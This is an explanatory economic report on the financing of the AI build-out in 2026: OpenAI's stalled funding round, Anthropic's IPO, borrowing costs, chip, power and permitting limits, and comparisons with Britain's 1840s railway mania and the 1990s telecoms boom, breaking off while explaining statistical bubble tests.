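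By the end of October, investors had committed about $11 billion to OpenAI. The company lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026) reported that backers from the United Arab Emirates would provide much of the money and that OpenAI might also raise some from wealthy individuals.

A month later, the total was still about $11 billion, and OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that persuading existing investors had taken "lots of arm twisting". Well-known investors, including MGX, SoftBank and Sequoia Capital, were still expected to take part. OpenAI had hoped to sell shares to the public in 2026 but moved the sale to the first half of 2027. Two investors thought it might then have to accept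 a valuation below $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that almost 100 million people were paying for its products. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, which is only about twice the annualised rate it reported in September. The forecast is plausible if investors trust the September figure, but OpenAI had just given them a reason to doubt it.

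The difficulty of raising the missing $9 billion matters more than the amount. The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, and at that rate $9 billion would last about ten weeks. OpenAI will need to raise far more than that before it expects to cover its costs.

OpenAI could probably have raised more if it had accepted a lower price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion of new shares is about 1.6% of the company. Raising the full $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion would have required giving up about 3.3%, which existing owners could easily bear. But a lower price would have embarrassed earlier investors, reduced the value of employees' shares and made a high price harder to defend when OpenAI goes public. The weak round is therefore good evidence that investors thought OpenAI was overpriced, but much weaker evidence that they wouldn't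 fund it at any price.

### Companies that still found money

Other companies raised far larger sums during the same months. The table combines Ma's figures with those of Faisal, Landymore and Parekh.

| Company | Source of money | Latest reported result, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First public share sale | Raised about $81bn in November |
| SpaceX | Debt | Borrowed $40bn |
| Microsoft | Debt | Borrowed $25bn |
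| Meta | New shares | Announced a plan to raise $95bn |
| Oracle | New shares and bonds | Announced a plan to raise $20bn |
| OpenAI | Private share sale | Secured about $11bn of $20bn |
| SB Energy, a SoftBank data-centre developer | First public share sale | Put the sale on hold |

SpaceX's $40 billion was more than all AI companies together borrowed in September. Meta's and Oracle's announcements are weaker evidence, because a company can announce a plan before it knows whether investors will buy.

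Bank of America's analysts said in late October that capital was still ample for investment-grade companies and for projects backed by a supplier. Like Morgan Stanley, Bank of America arranges such deals. Its point about investment-grade companies fits the table. Its point about suppliers is less reassuring, because lenders who will finance a data centre only when a chipmaker guarantees the loan may doubt that the data centre can repay it.

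Anthropic's IPO was the largest test of investors' appetite. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. Faisal puts the total raised at more than $100 billion, perhaps because it includes shares sold on top of the base offering.

The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had originally expected, and within a week the shares had fallen below $83. But *Fortune* reported that by December 4 they stood about 45% above the offer price. That values Anthropic at roughly $2.2 trillion.

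The money also makes Anthropic much less likely to run out of cash. It had $132 billion in September, which would have lasted until early 2030 if its revenue had stayed at $80 billion a year and it had ordered no more compute. With another $81 billion, it could pay its existing compute bills until after the end of 2030 even if its revenue didn't grow.

### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic sold its shares in a falling market. The main index of chip companies fell for six trading days in a row up to October 14 and lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Phillips reported that Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its results, a week before Alphabet's record fall. The Nasdaq Composite index, which contains many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, two days after the Democrats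 won the midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026) put the index about 12% below its October record.

Some young companies put off selling shares. The Nvidia-backed Australian data-centre operator Firmus delayed its first share sale in October, as SB Energy did. The delays suggest that owners and investors disagreed about price, since an owner willing to accept any offer could usually have sold.

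### Is money running out, or are investors becoming choosier?

There are several possible explanations for these events, and each predicts something different about who should have trouble raising money.

| Explanation | Strong AI companies | Weak AI companies | Companies outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital is running out | Pay more, and some can't raise what they want | Can't raise money at a price they can afford | Pay more because AI companies want the same money |
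| Investors are sorting strong firms from weak ones | Pay about the same | Pay much more | Pay about the same |
| Interest rates have risen | Pay more, roughly in line with the government | Pay more, also roughly in line with the government | Pay more, roughly in line with the government |
| Politics is delaying data centres | Pay about the same, unless much of their spending is at risk | Pay more if they depend on unfinished sites | Pay about the same |

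Higher interest rates explain some of the general rise in borrowing costs, but little of the rise in CoreWeave's. Riskier American companies were paying an average of 8.41% in mid-October, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's yield had risen by more than five percentage points since June. If the average for riskier companies had risen as much, it would have been only about 3% in June, less than the US government pays on its long-term debt.

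Rising interest rates were probably not the main cause of CoreWeave's fall. On the morning of October 14, higher inflation than investors had expected briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.30%, and Phillips and Peck thought this might have contributed. But investors had already been selling CoreWeave's bonds the day before. By the evening, government yields had come back down, apparently because investors worried about AI were moving into safer assets, but CoreWeave's bonds had not recovered.

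Politics matters most for data centres that aren't finished. At 7% interest, each month of delay on an $18 billion project costs about $105 million before any rent comes in, which helps explain the discount on Oracle's loan. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that linked higher borrowing costs in November to new political obstacles for data centres. The election itself can't have been the main cause, because CoreWeave's yield had passed 15% almost three weeks before the midterms and rose by only about another point by the end of election week. The timing doesn't rule out politics, though, since investors may have seen the result coming.

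OpenAI and Anthropic offer a better comparison, because they sell similar products and faced the same interest rates, politics and falling share prices. Anthropic raised $81 billion, while OpenAI couldn't raise $20 billion. Anthropic's investors could read detailed accounts that showed revenue well above its compute bill. OpenAI's investors had less information, and the company's losses were much larger. The comparison isn't perfect, because public investors can also sell their shares more easily, but it strongly supports the view that investors were distinguishing strong companies from weak ones.

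But a shortage of capital might look much the same at first. If there isn't enough money for everybody, investors will fund the safest companies and turn away the rest. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's share sale. That could mean that OpenAI looked expensive next to Anthropic, or that Anthropic took money OpenAI might otherwise have received.

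The total amount borrowed helps show whether investors were withdrawing or companies were simply asking for more money. Borrowing costs would rise in either case, but the amount borrowed would fall in the first and rise in the second. By late October, American corporate bond sales for the year had passed the record set during the pandemic, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports JPMorgan's calculation that AI companies' debt in 2026 equalled 68% of the US government's new long-term borrowing. Over the whole year, investors therefore supplied much more money than before and charged more for it.

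There were early signs that the pressure was reaching stronger companies. Owen reports that insuring even the safest AI companies' debt had become more expensive, though it was still cheap. In September, the investment firm Apollo warned that insuring the big cloud companies' debt cost 0.6 percentage points a year more than insuring banks' debt. The two had once cost the same. Higher interest rates can't explain the gap, because they affect banks too. But a weak company such as Oracle may have raised the group's average.

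More careful choices by investors, along with a general rise in interest rates, explain most of what happened up to early December 2026. Strong companies could still raise capital, although some lenders were close to their own limits. Meta's $95 billion share sale will be a harder test than anything in the table because it is larger than Anthropic's base offering and Meta is too profitable for investors to dismiss as weak. If Meta has to settle for much less money, that would be the first good evidence that the shortage has spread from weak companies to strong ones.

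## Could chips, power or public consent run short before money does?

In the autumn of 2026, chips, power and finished buildings were scarcer than money for the strongest companies. Late deliveries were holding Microsoft back more than a lack of money was. Weaker companies were already short of money, and late projects made the shortage worse. CoreWeave, for example, was already facing interest of about 15% on new unsecured bonds.

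### How fast computing power can grow

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia may also have been between chip generations, since it had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

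This growth rate fits what companies were spending. The four largest spenders' capital expenditure grew by 84% in a year, and by Hao and Merrill's figures a dollar bought 1.37 times as many operations each year. Multiplying the two increases gives 2.5-fold growth. Returning to sixfold growth would require the four to raise their spending from about $730 billion in 2026 to more than $3 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI also notes that AI capital expenditure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a sharp acceleration in chip output would require dramatic economic changes.

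A lab can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger share of the total. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated how long that can last. He expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. His figure for 2026 is at least twice Amodei's rough estimate from February, but he expects much slower growth than the tripling Amodei assumed. OpenAI and Anthropic began 2026 with about 2 gigawatts each and were heading for nearly 6 each by the end of the year. The table shows what would happen if both kept tripling.

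| Year | The two labs' total at year end | Added by the two labs | Added worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 GW | 8 GW | 30 GW |
| 2027 | 36 GW | 24 GW | 50 GW |
| 2028 | 108 GW | 72 GW | 70 GW |

In 2028 the two labs would need slightly more new capacity than the whole world is expected to add, so at least one of them would have to slow down by then, however much money it has. Their computing power could still grow faster than their electricity use, because new chips, according to Dylan Patel, do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

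### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, using a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that the four largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but getting much more memory and packaging required new manufacturing capacity.

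Suppliers can expand capacity quickly, as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) did with chip packaging. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI, but TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory then became the larger expense. In *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, Somala (2026) reports that the four designers' spending on memory rose from $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of their component spending. At that share, if memory prices doubled, a chip's components would cost 63% more without adding any computing power. Some of the growth in AI spending may therefore reflect higher prices instead of more chips.

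An existing factory needs about four months to turn an order for logic dies into finished AI chips, but a new factory takes years to build. It also needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. Dylan Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of its most advanced machines in 2030.

Dwarkesh Patel doubted that such a limit could last. By his rough figures, $6 billion of chip factories can make enough chips for another gigawatt every year, and each gigawatt brings in $100 billion in annual revenue. With so much to gain, he argued, somebody would pay for more mirrors. His revenue figure is probably too high, since Dylan Patel put even Anthropic's best results at about half that, but halving it hardly weakens the argument. Raising output from 70 to 100 gigawatts a year would cost about $180 billion in factories, less than a tenth of the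 $2 trillion that Dylan Patel expects the industry to invest in 2027.

Dylan Patel agreed about the incentive but not the timing. Demand from labs reaches the mirror makers only after cloud companies, chip designers and chip manufacturers have each raised their orders. A factory owner also has reason to be careful, because the factory must stay busy long after today's contracts end. TSMC is expanding and plans to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

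Chip supply was still growing fast in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter as in the second. But rents for Nvidia's chips were still rising in late November, so supply had not caught up with demand.

### Electricity, grid connections and construction

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. New Carlisle had recently overtaken SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger. To add 30 gigawatts in a year, the industry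 has to build the equivalent of 29 New Carlisles.

The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by May 2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, will have 2,263 megawatts when it is completed that spring. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, so a larger one would probably have to be under construction already to open by then. The size of a single site matters more for training than for inference.

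Connecting a data centre to the grid can take much longer than building it. Nscale, a British neocloud, planned a data centre in Loughton, near London, where the grid may not deliver enough power until the 2030s. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report that Microsoft has pulled out as the site's main customer. Parekh adds that American regulators are refusing some grid connections unless developers supply their own power. Many developers now plan to do so. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 would generate all their electricity off the grid.

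Companies that generate power on site wait for equipment instead of a grid connection. Dylan Patel says some people have bought gas turbines just to resell them at a profit. Skilled labour is another limit, since an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

Companies also have to commit to power and buildings earlier than to chips. Suppose the industry orders turbines two years ahead, puts up buildings one year ahead and buys chips last. Under Dylan Patel's forecast, the industry would pay for 50 gigawatts of chips, 70 gigawatts of buildings and more than 90 gigawatts of turbines in 2027. If demand in 2028 was lower than expected, companies could cancel many of their chip orders, but they would already own the buildings.

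Many announced projects will never get that far. Parekh cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that only about 35% of planned American capacity is credible. A long list of proposals is therefore poor evidence of a coming glut.

### Opposition to data centres

Local opponents have blocked or delayed many American data center projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the main count, found about as much disruption in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The table also includes Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026); a third-quarter estimate from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026); and a separate count by the data firm RegLayer, which Parekh reports.

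| Period | What the source counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 75 | $130bn |
| April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | 45 | $68bn |
| July–September 2026 | Halted | – | $64bn |
| 2026 up to mid-October | Large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked | At least 47 | – |

The rows can't be added into a total, because the sources count different things and the same project can be counted as delayed in two quarters. The fall after March doesn't prove that opposition weakened. McLaren reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter, and a cancelled project reduces supply more than a delayed one.

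The projects disrupted in the first half of the year were worth $198 billion, about a third of Goldman Sachs' estimate of American AI investment in 2026. The effect on that year's spending was much smaller, since developers would have spread the cost over several years. They can still build many of the delayed projects and move some of the blocked ones. If Bernstein is right, they would not have built others anyway.

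New laws could do more damage than fights over single projects. State legislators filed over 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and 14 states considered a statewide moratorium. Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York has since imposed a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and Cleveland has paused new standalone ones, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Bans like these can also stop developers from proposing projects, which then don't appear in any count.

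Opposition to data centres has also spread widely. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 opposition groups in 49 states. Parekh cites a poll in which more than 60% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. He also reports that governors of both parties, including Greg Abbott in Texas and Kathy Hochul in New York, have moved to make developers pay more or to pause their projects. State and local decisions therefore probably matter more than the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, because states and towns control most of the permits.

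Companies can't easily avoid American politics. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. But developers have started to look elsewhere. North America's share of the power in giant new data center proposals fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute.

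Parekh argues that moratoriums on data centres only postpone the shortage by a few years or push construction elsewhere. He is right if demand keeps growing, but if it doesn't, a town that blocks a data centre may save the company planning it from a large loss.

### Does scarcity prevent overbuilding?

A shortage of chips or power limits how much excess capacity companies can build when they overestimate demand. Suppose the industry expects demand to reach 400 units of capacity, but its suppliers can deliver only enough for a total of 250. If demand turns out to be 200, 50 units stand idle, rather than the 200 that would be idle if the industry had built all 400.

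Scarcity also keeps rents high, which helps owners recover their money. Dylan Patel puts the usual rent at $10–15 million a year for each megawatt, but SpaceX has charged labs $25–40 million for capacity at short notice. A megawatt of computing equipment costs about $40–50 million, so at the top rate SpaceX could earn that back in little more than a year.

Most neoclouds can't take advantage of high rents. Their lenders want a signed customer before construction starts, so the neoclouds have to agree on a rent long before they have anything to sell. SpaceX and Meta can build first and choose a customer later, because they can borrow against the whole company. High rents therefore benefit firms that already have money the most.

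The same shortage moves spending towards equilibrium only while it lasts, and it can cause overbuilding later. Buyers who expect to receive only part of what they order have a reason to order more than they need. Suppliers see a long queue and expand, but the new factories open years later, when some of the orders may have disappeared.

Computing capacity could plausibly stay ahead of demand for short requests into 2027. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's latest chips could have produced up to 20 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a second for short requests, against demand of at most 4 billion. Token use was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, so if both trends continued, demand would catch up in about a year and a half. For the very long requests that AI agents make, the chips could have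 produced only 500 million tokens a second, so there may already have been a shortage.

The tenfold figure probably overstates growth in demand for computing, because some of the increase came from smaller, cheaper models. Better chips and software are also raising supply. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

### What a six-month delay costs

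The cost of a delay depends on how much the developer has already spent. Suppose a developer borrows the full $10 billion for a site, with $3.5 billion going to the building and $6.5 billion to chips and other equipment that last five years. The site then opens six months late.

| Cost of the delay | At 7% interest | At 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, if only the building is paid for | $123m | $263m |
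| Interest, if the equipment is paid for too | $350m | $750m |
| Wear on the idle equipment | $650m | $650m |
| Total with the equipment paid for | $1.0bn | $1.4bn |

If the finished site is expected to return 10% a year, or $1 billion, interest at 7% during the delay uses up about four months of that return, and interest at 15% uses up about nine. The loss on idle equipment may be smaller during a chip shortage, when the owner can move the chips to another building or sell them at a good price.

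Delays this expensive make it worth paying a lot for electricity. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion and an on-site gas plant adds $2.5 billion. Once the company has paid for the chips, interest at 7% costs $3.5 billion a year, so the plant pays for itself if it lets the site open about nine months sooner. At 15%, four months is enough. The company with the weakest credit therefore gains the most from buying its own power plant, but it will also find it hardest to borrow the extra money.

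A developer can also lose its customer because of a delay. Parekh reports that Anthropic can leave a $45 billion contract with Nscale if a major project in West Virginia runs late. In August, Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running, out of nearly 500,000 planned. If a late transformer could let the customer leave, lenders may charge more or refuse to lend, leaving the developer with less money to finish the site. So a physical shortage can become a funding shortfall even if demand for AI is strong.

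### What a shortage does inside a lab

A lab that runs short of computing power can ration its customers, rent more at a high price or take chips from its researchers. Suppose it lacks 100 megawatts to serve customers who would pay $50 million a year per megawatt, roughly the most that Anthropic has earned by Dylan Patel's estimate. If it turns them away, it gives up $5 billion a year. If it rents capacity at $40 million a megawatt, it pays $4 billion and keeps $1 billion. If it takes the chips from research, it earns the full $5 billion but loses the value of that research.

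The lab should therefore take chips from research only if the research done on them is worth less than the $4 billion it would cost to rent replacements. Expensive rentals can make sense even though they reduce the margin, as they reduced Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026.

AI companies have also rationed access. According to the podcast SuperDataScience, Anthropic introduced weekly limits in August 2025 after a few users had kept its programming tool running around the clock. GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers, temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its AI assistant. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that Anthropic later changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up some opportunities because it lacked computing power. Epoch AI expects that if shortages continue, the best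 models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

A lab that needs chips for customers can do fewer experiments and keep its main training run going, though its models may be weaker a year or two later as a result. Dylan Patel estimates that labs have used about 50% of their computing power for research experiments, 10% for developing the models they release and 40% for inference. Anthropic's initial training run for its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, a small part of the company's capacity.

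He thinks labs have recently done the opposite and moved computing power from customers to research. His evidence is that Anthropic kept adding capacity during 2026 while its revenue growth slowed. This is weak evidence because price cuts and competition from OpenAI also slowed its revenue growth. But this shift will become more expensive as labs grow. If a lab with 20 gigawatts raised its training share from 60% to 70%, it would take 2 gigawatts away from customers. At $50 million of annual revenue per megawatt, the lab would give up $100 billion a year, provided that customers wanted to buy that much.

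## What do earlier building booms and tests for bubbles show?

In 1847, British investors put 7.3% of their country's output into building railways. Many of them would have earned more from government bonds, but Britain ended up with arguably the best transport network in the world. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, and several of the largest went bankrupt before internet traffic grew enough to fill it.

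### Britain's railway boom of the 1840s

By 1844, the railways that investors had paid for in the 1830s were doing well. A few lines paid dividends of 10% a year, while government bonds paid about 3%. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a history by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, describes the rush to build more. Each new line needed Parliament's approval. At the end of 1843 the network had 2,044 miles of track, and in 1846 alone Parliament approved another 4,538.

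Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. They bought shares in instalments. The buyer of a £20 share might put down £1 and owe the other £19, which the company would demand a few pounds at a time as it built the line. Buyers could therefore commit to paying far more money than they had, much as an AI lab does when it signs a contract for future compute.

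| Year | Railway investment | Share of output | Miles in service | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1m | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9m | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1m | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1m | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1852 | £9.7m | 1.7% | 7,336 | £2,045 |

Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and lost 64% of their value by October 1849. But investment more than tripled in the first two years of that fall, because shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. AI companies have also signed contracts for years ahead, so the fall in their share prices in autumn 2026 is weak evidence that their spending will drop soon.

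Money became scarce in stages. Harvests failed, interest rates rose, and in the autumn of 1847 a panic nearly brought down the British financial system. Building slowed but continued until 1849, when companies slashed their dividends and the public learned that George Hudson, the "Railway King", had been falsifying his companies' accounts. By 1852, investment was 78% below its peak.

Shareholders had a good reason to keep paying for lines they no longer believed in. Suppose a line costs £1 million, the company has already spent £600,000, and the finished line will earn £25,000 a year. That is a poor return on the full cost, 2.5%, but a 6.25% return on the £400,000 still to be spent. If the company stops building, the line earns nothing. The same calculation applies to a half-built data centre.

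Odlyzko traces the losses to several moderate errors that multiplied. The official forecasts implied a profit of about 7% on capital. But construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. Suppose a line was forecast to cost £1 million and bring in £117,000 a year, with £70,000 left after running costs. With all three errors, it would have cost £1.5 million and brought in about £76,000 a year, with £38,000 left after running costs, a return of 2.5%. Any one error alone would have left a return of more than 4%.

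The actual result was close to that. *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives an average dividend of about 2.8% on ordinary railway shares from 1849 to 1858. Established companies did badly too, because many had bought or leased new lines at high prices. Charlotte Brontë's shares in one of Hudson's railways were issued at £50 and once reached £120, but were worth £20 at the end of 1849. Darwin's shares in a stronger company had fallen by about 55% from their peak.

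The public used the new lines as soon as they opened, but not enough to keep revenue per mile from falling by 27% between 1845 and 1848. Revenue per mile didn't return to its 1845 level until 1856.

Railway investors persisted in the 1840s partly because doing so had worked in the previous boom. That boom was about half the size, and many people called it a folly. Railway shares collapsed in 1837, but Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) shows that investors eventually made money. Shareholders in the 1840s therefore treated falling prices as another temporary loss of confidence, but this time the lower prices were justified.

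### The telecoms boom of 1996 to 2002

A 1996 law opened America's local telephone markets to competition just as the public was discovering the internet. Capital spending by listed telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of American output. The companies raised money by selling shares and bonds and by borrowing from banks and their own suppliers.

A false statistic made almost any amount of fibre look reasonable. Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over five years, traffic would grow about 300,000-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second. Engineers were also learning to send many more signals down each strand, so the country needed even less new fibre than the true growth in traffic implied.

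Equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy from them. Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000, more than a fifth of its yearly sales. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered businesses wireless connections. Winstar spent much of the money on Lucent's equipment, and Lucent reported those purchases as sales. A court later found that Lucent had used its power as a lender to make Winstar buy equipment it didn't need yet, and some it would never need, so that Lucent could report more revenue.

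After technology shares began to fall in March 2000, young telecoms companies could no longer sell shares or bonds, so they couldn't finish their networks or repay their loans. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after its supplier Lucent refused to lend it more. Suppliers lost orders just as their loans to customers went bad. Lucent's shares fell from over $80 to less than $1.

By 2003, investment had dropped by more than half. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting that its accounts were false. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

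Telecoms companies were using only 2.7% of the country's optical fibre in 2002. Much of the rest came into use over the following decade, as homes got broadband and people began to watch video online, but the original investors gained little from that. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide network, and a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million, which valued all of it at about $400 million.

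### Is the AI boom already bigger?

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, puts average investment at 2.2% of American output for railways, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, and 3.6% for AI. The railway figure covers 1870 to 1890 and the telecoms figure 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The AI figure is a projection for 2025 to 2032, so most of that money has not been spent yet. A chart that Parekh published in October 2026 mislabels these averages as "peak investment".

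The projection requires $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States over eight years. Goldman Sachs estimated American AI investment at $581 billion in 2026. Even if 2025 had matched that, the other six years would have to average about $1.5 trillion each. In the March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projected an average of only 2.8% for AI and put telecoms at 0.8%. He has also said that the historical figures don't all use the same method, and the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and carriages.

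The comparison is different for single years. Tunguz puts spending on American railways at 6.0% of output in 1870 and on telecoms at 1.2% in 2000. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) puts AI spending at about 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, counting data-centre construction, networking equipment and only the part of computer spending above its earlier trend. Fortune (2026) gets 2–3% by counting everything that American technology companies and AI labs plan to spend, some of it abroad.

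| Boom | Share of national output | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7.3% | Peak year, 1847 |
| British railways | 3.8% | Average, 1844–1851 |
| American railways | 6.0% | 1870 |
| American railways | 2.2% | Average, 1870–1890 |
| American telecoms | 1.2% | Peak year, 2000 |
| American telecoms | 1.1% | Average, 1996–2003 |
| American AI | 0.8% | First quarter of 2026, narrow measure |
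| American AI | About 1.8% | 2026, from Goldman Sachs' estimate |
| American AI | 3.6% | Projected average, 2025–2032 |

Over eight years, Britain's boom was about as large as the one Van Nieuwerburgh projects for AI. In a single year, it reached 7.3% of national output. The same share of American output in 2026 would be about $2.3 trillion, far more than AI spending has reached in any year. The AI boom is probably already bigger than the telecoms boom was, although Epoch AI's narrow measure doesn't show it.

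### Where the comparison fails

The three booms differ most in who supplied the money.

| | British railways | American telecoms | AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Individuals, in instalments | Shares, bonds, bank loans and suppliers' loans | Profits of existing businesses, then bonds, leases and shares |
| What stopped it | Panic in 1847, dividend cuts in 1849 | Falling share and bond prices from 2000 | It hasn't stopped, but weak borrowers pay much more |
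| Fall in investment | 78% in five years | More than half in three years | None yet |
| Who failed | Mainly shareholders, and Hudson | Winstar, Global Crossing, WorldCom and many others | No leading lab or hyperscaler |
| Use of the assets | Immediate, at lower revenue per mile | Mostly unused in 2002 | Heavy |

Unlike Winstar, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta can survive a bad investment because they have other profitable businesses. Neoclouds and some labs have no such businesses, so they look much more like the young telecoms companies.

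Today's data centres are heavily used, unlike the networks built in the telecoms boom, but the railways were heavily used too. British railways earned more per mile in 1845 than in any of the previous few years for which figures exist, and investors took that as a reason to build thousands of miles more. The later lines lowered average earnings per mile, and the data centres now under construction could lower average earnings in the same way.

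Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than railway track or fibre. Fibre that lay unused in 2002 was still usable in 2010, but a chip would have little value left after eight idle years. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, so if companies build too much, only about a third of their spending will still be useful a decade later, mainly the buildings and power connections.

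One advantage of short-lived equipment is that owners have to keep buying replacements, so spending falls less when growth stops. The Federal Reserve's *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (2026) illustrates how a better technology leads an economy to build up a new stock of equipment, and how investment falls once that stock is large enough, even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose an industry expands its stock by 40 units a year until it has 300. If units last twenty years, annual purchases, including replacements, fall from about 53 in the last year of growth to 15 afterwards, a drop of 72%. If units last five years, purchases fall from 92 to 60, a drop of 35%.

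The fall in British railway investment therefore does not by itself prove that there was a bubble. If demand for AI holds up when growth ends, owners will still need to replace chips, so spending should fall by less than it did for the railways. If demand collapses, owners can stop replacing chips, and spending could fall faster than it did for the railways.

### How statistical tests for bubbles work

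Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that an asset's future earnings can't justify:

> price = value of future earnings + bubble

Investors may knowingly pay for the bubble if they expect to sell to someone else at a higher price. Suppose they want a return of 10% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst. The bubble then has to grow by 37.5% each year it survives, because 80% of 1.375 is 1.10. Such a bubble therefore tends to grow faster and faster relative to the asset's earnings.

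*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reviews the main ways to test for a bubble. The simplest is to estimate what an asset should be worth and compare that with its price, but the estimate depends heavily on the forecast. If a share will earn $5 next year and investors want a 10% return, it is worth $100 if earnings grow by 5% a year forever, but $167 if they grow by 7%. A price of $150 would therefore suggest a bubble under the first forecast but look like a bargain under the second.

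A second method looks only at how the price moves. It fits an equation to past prices:

> change in price = a + b × previous price + random change

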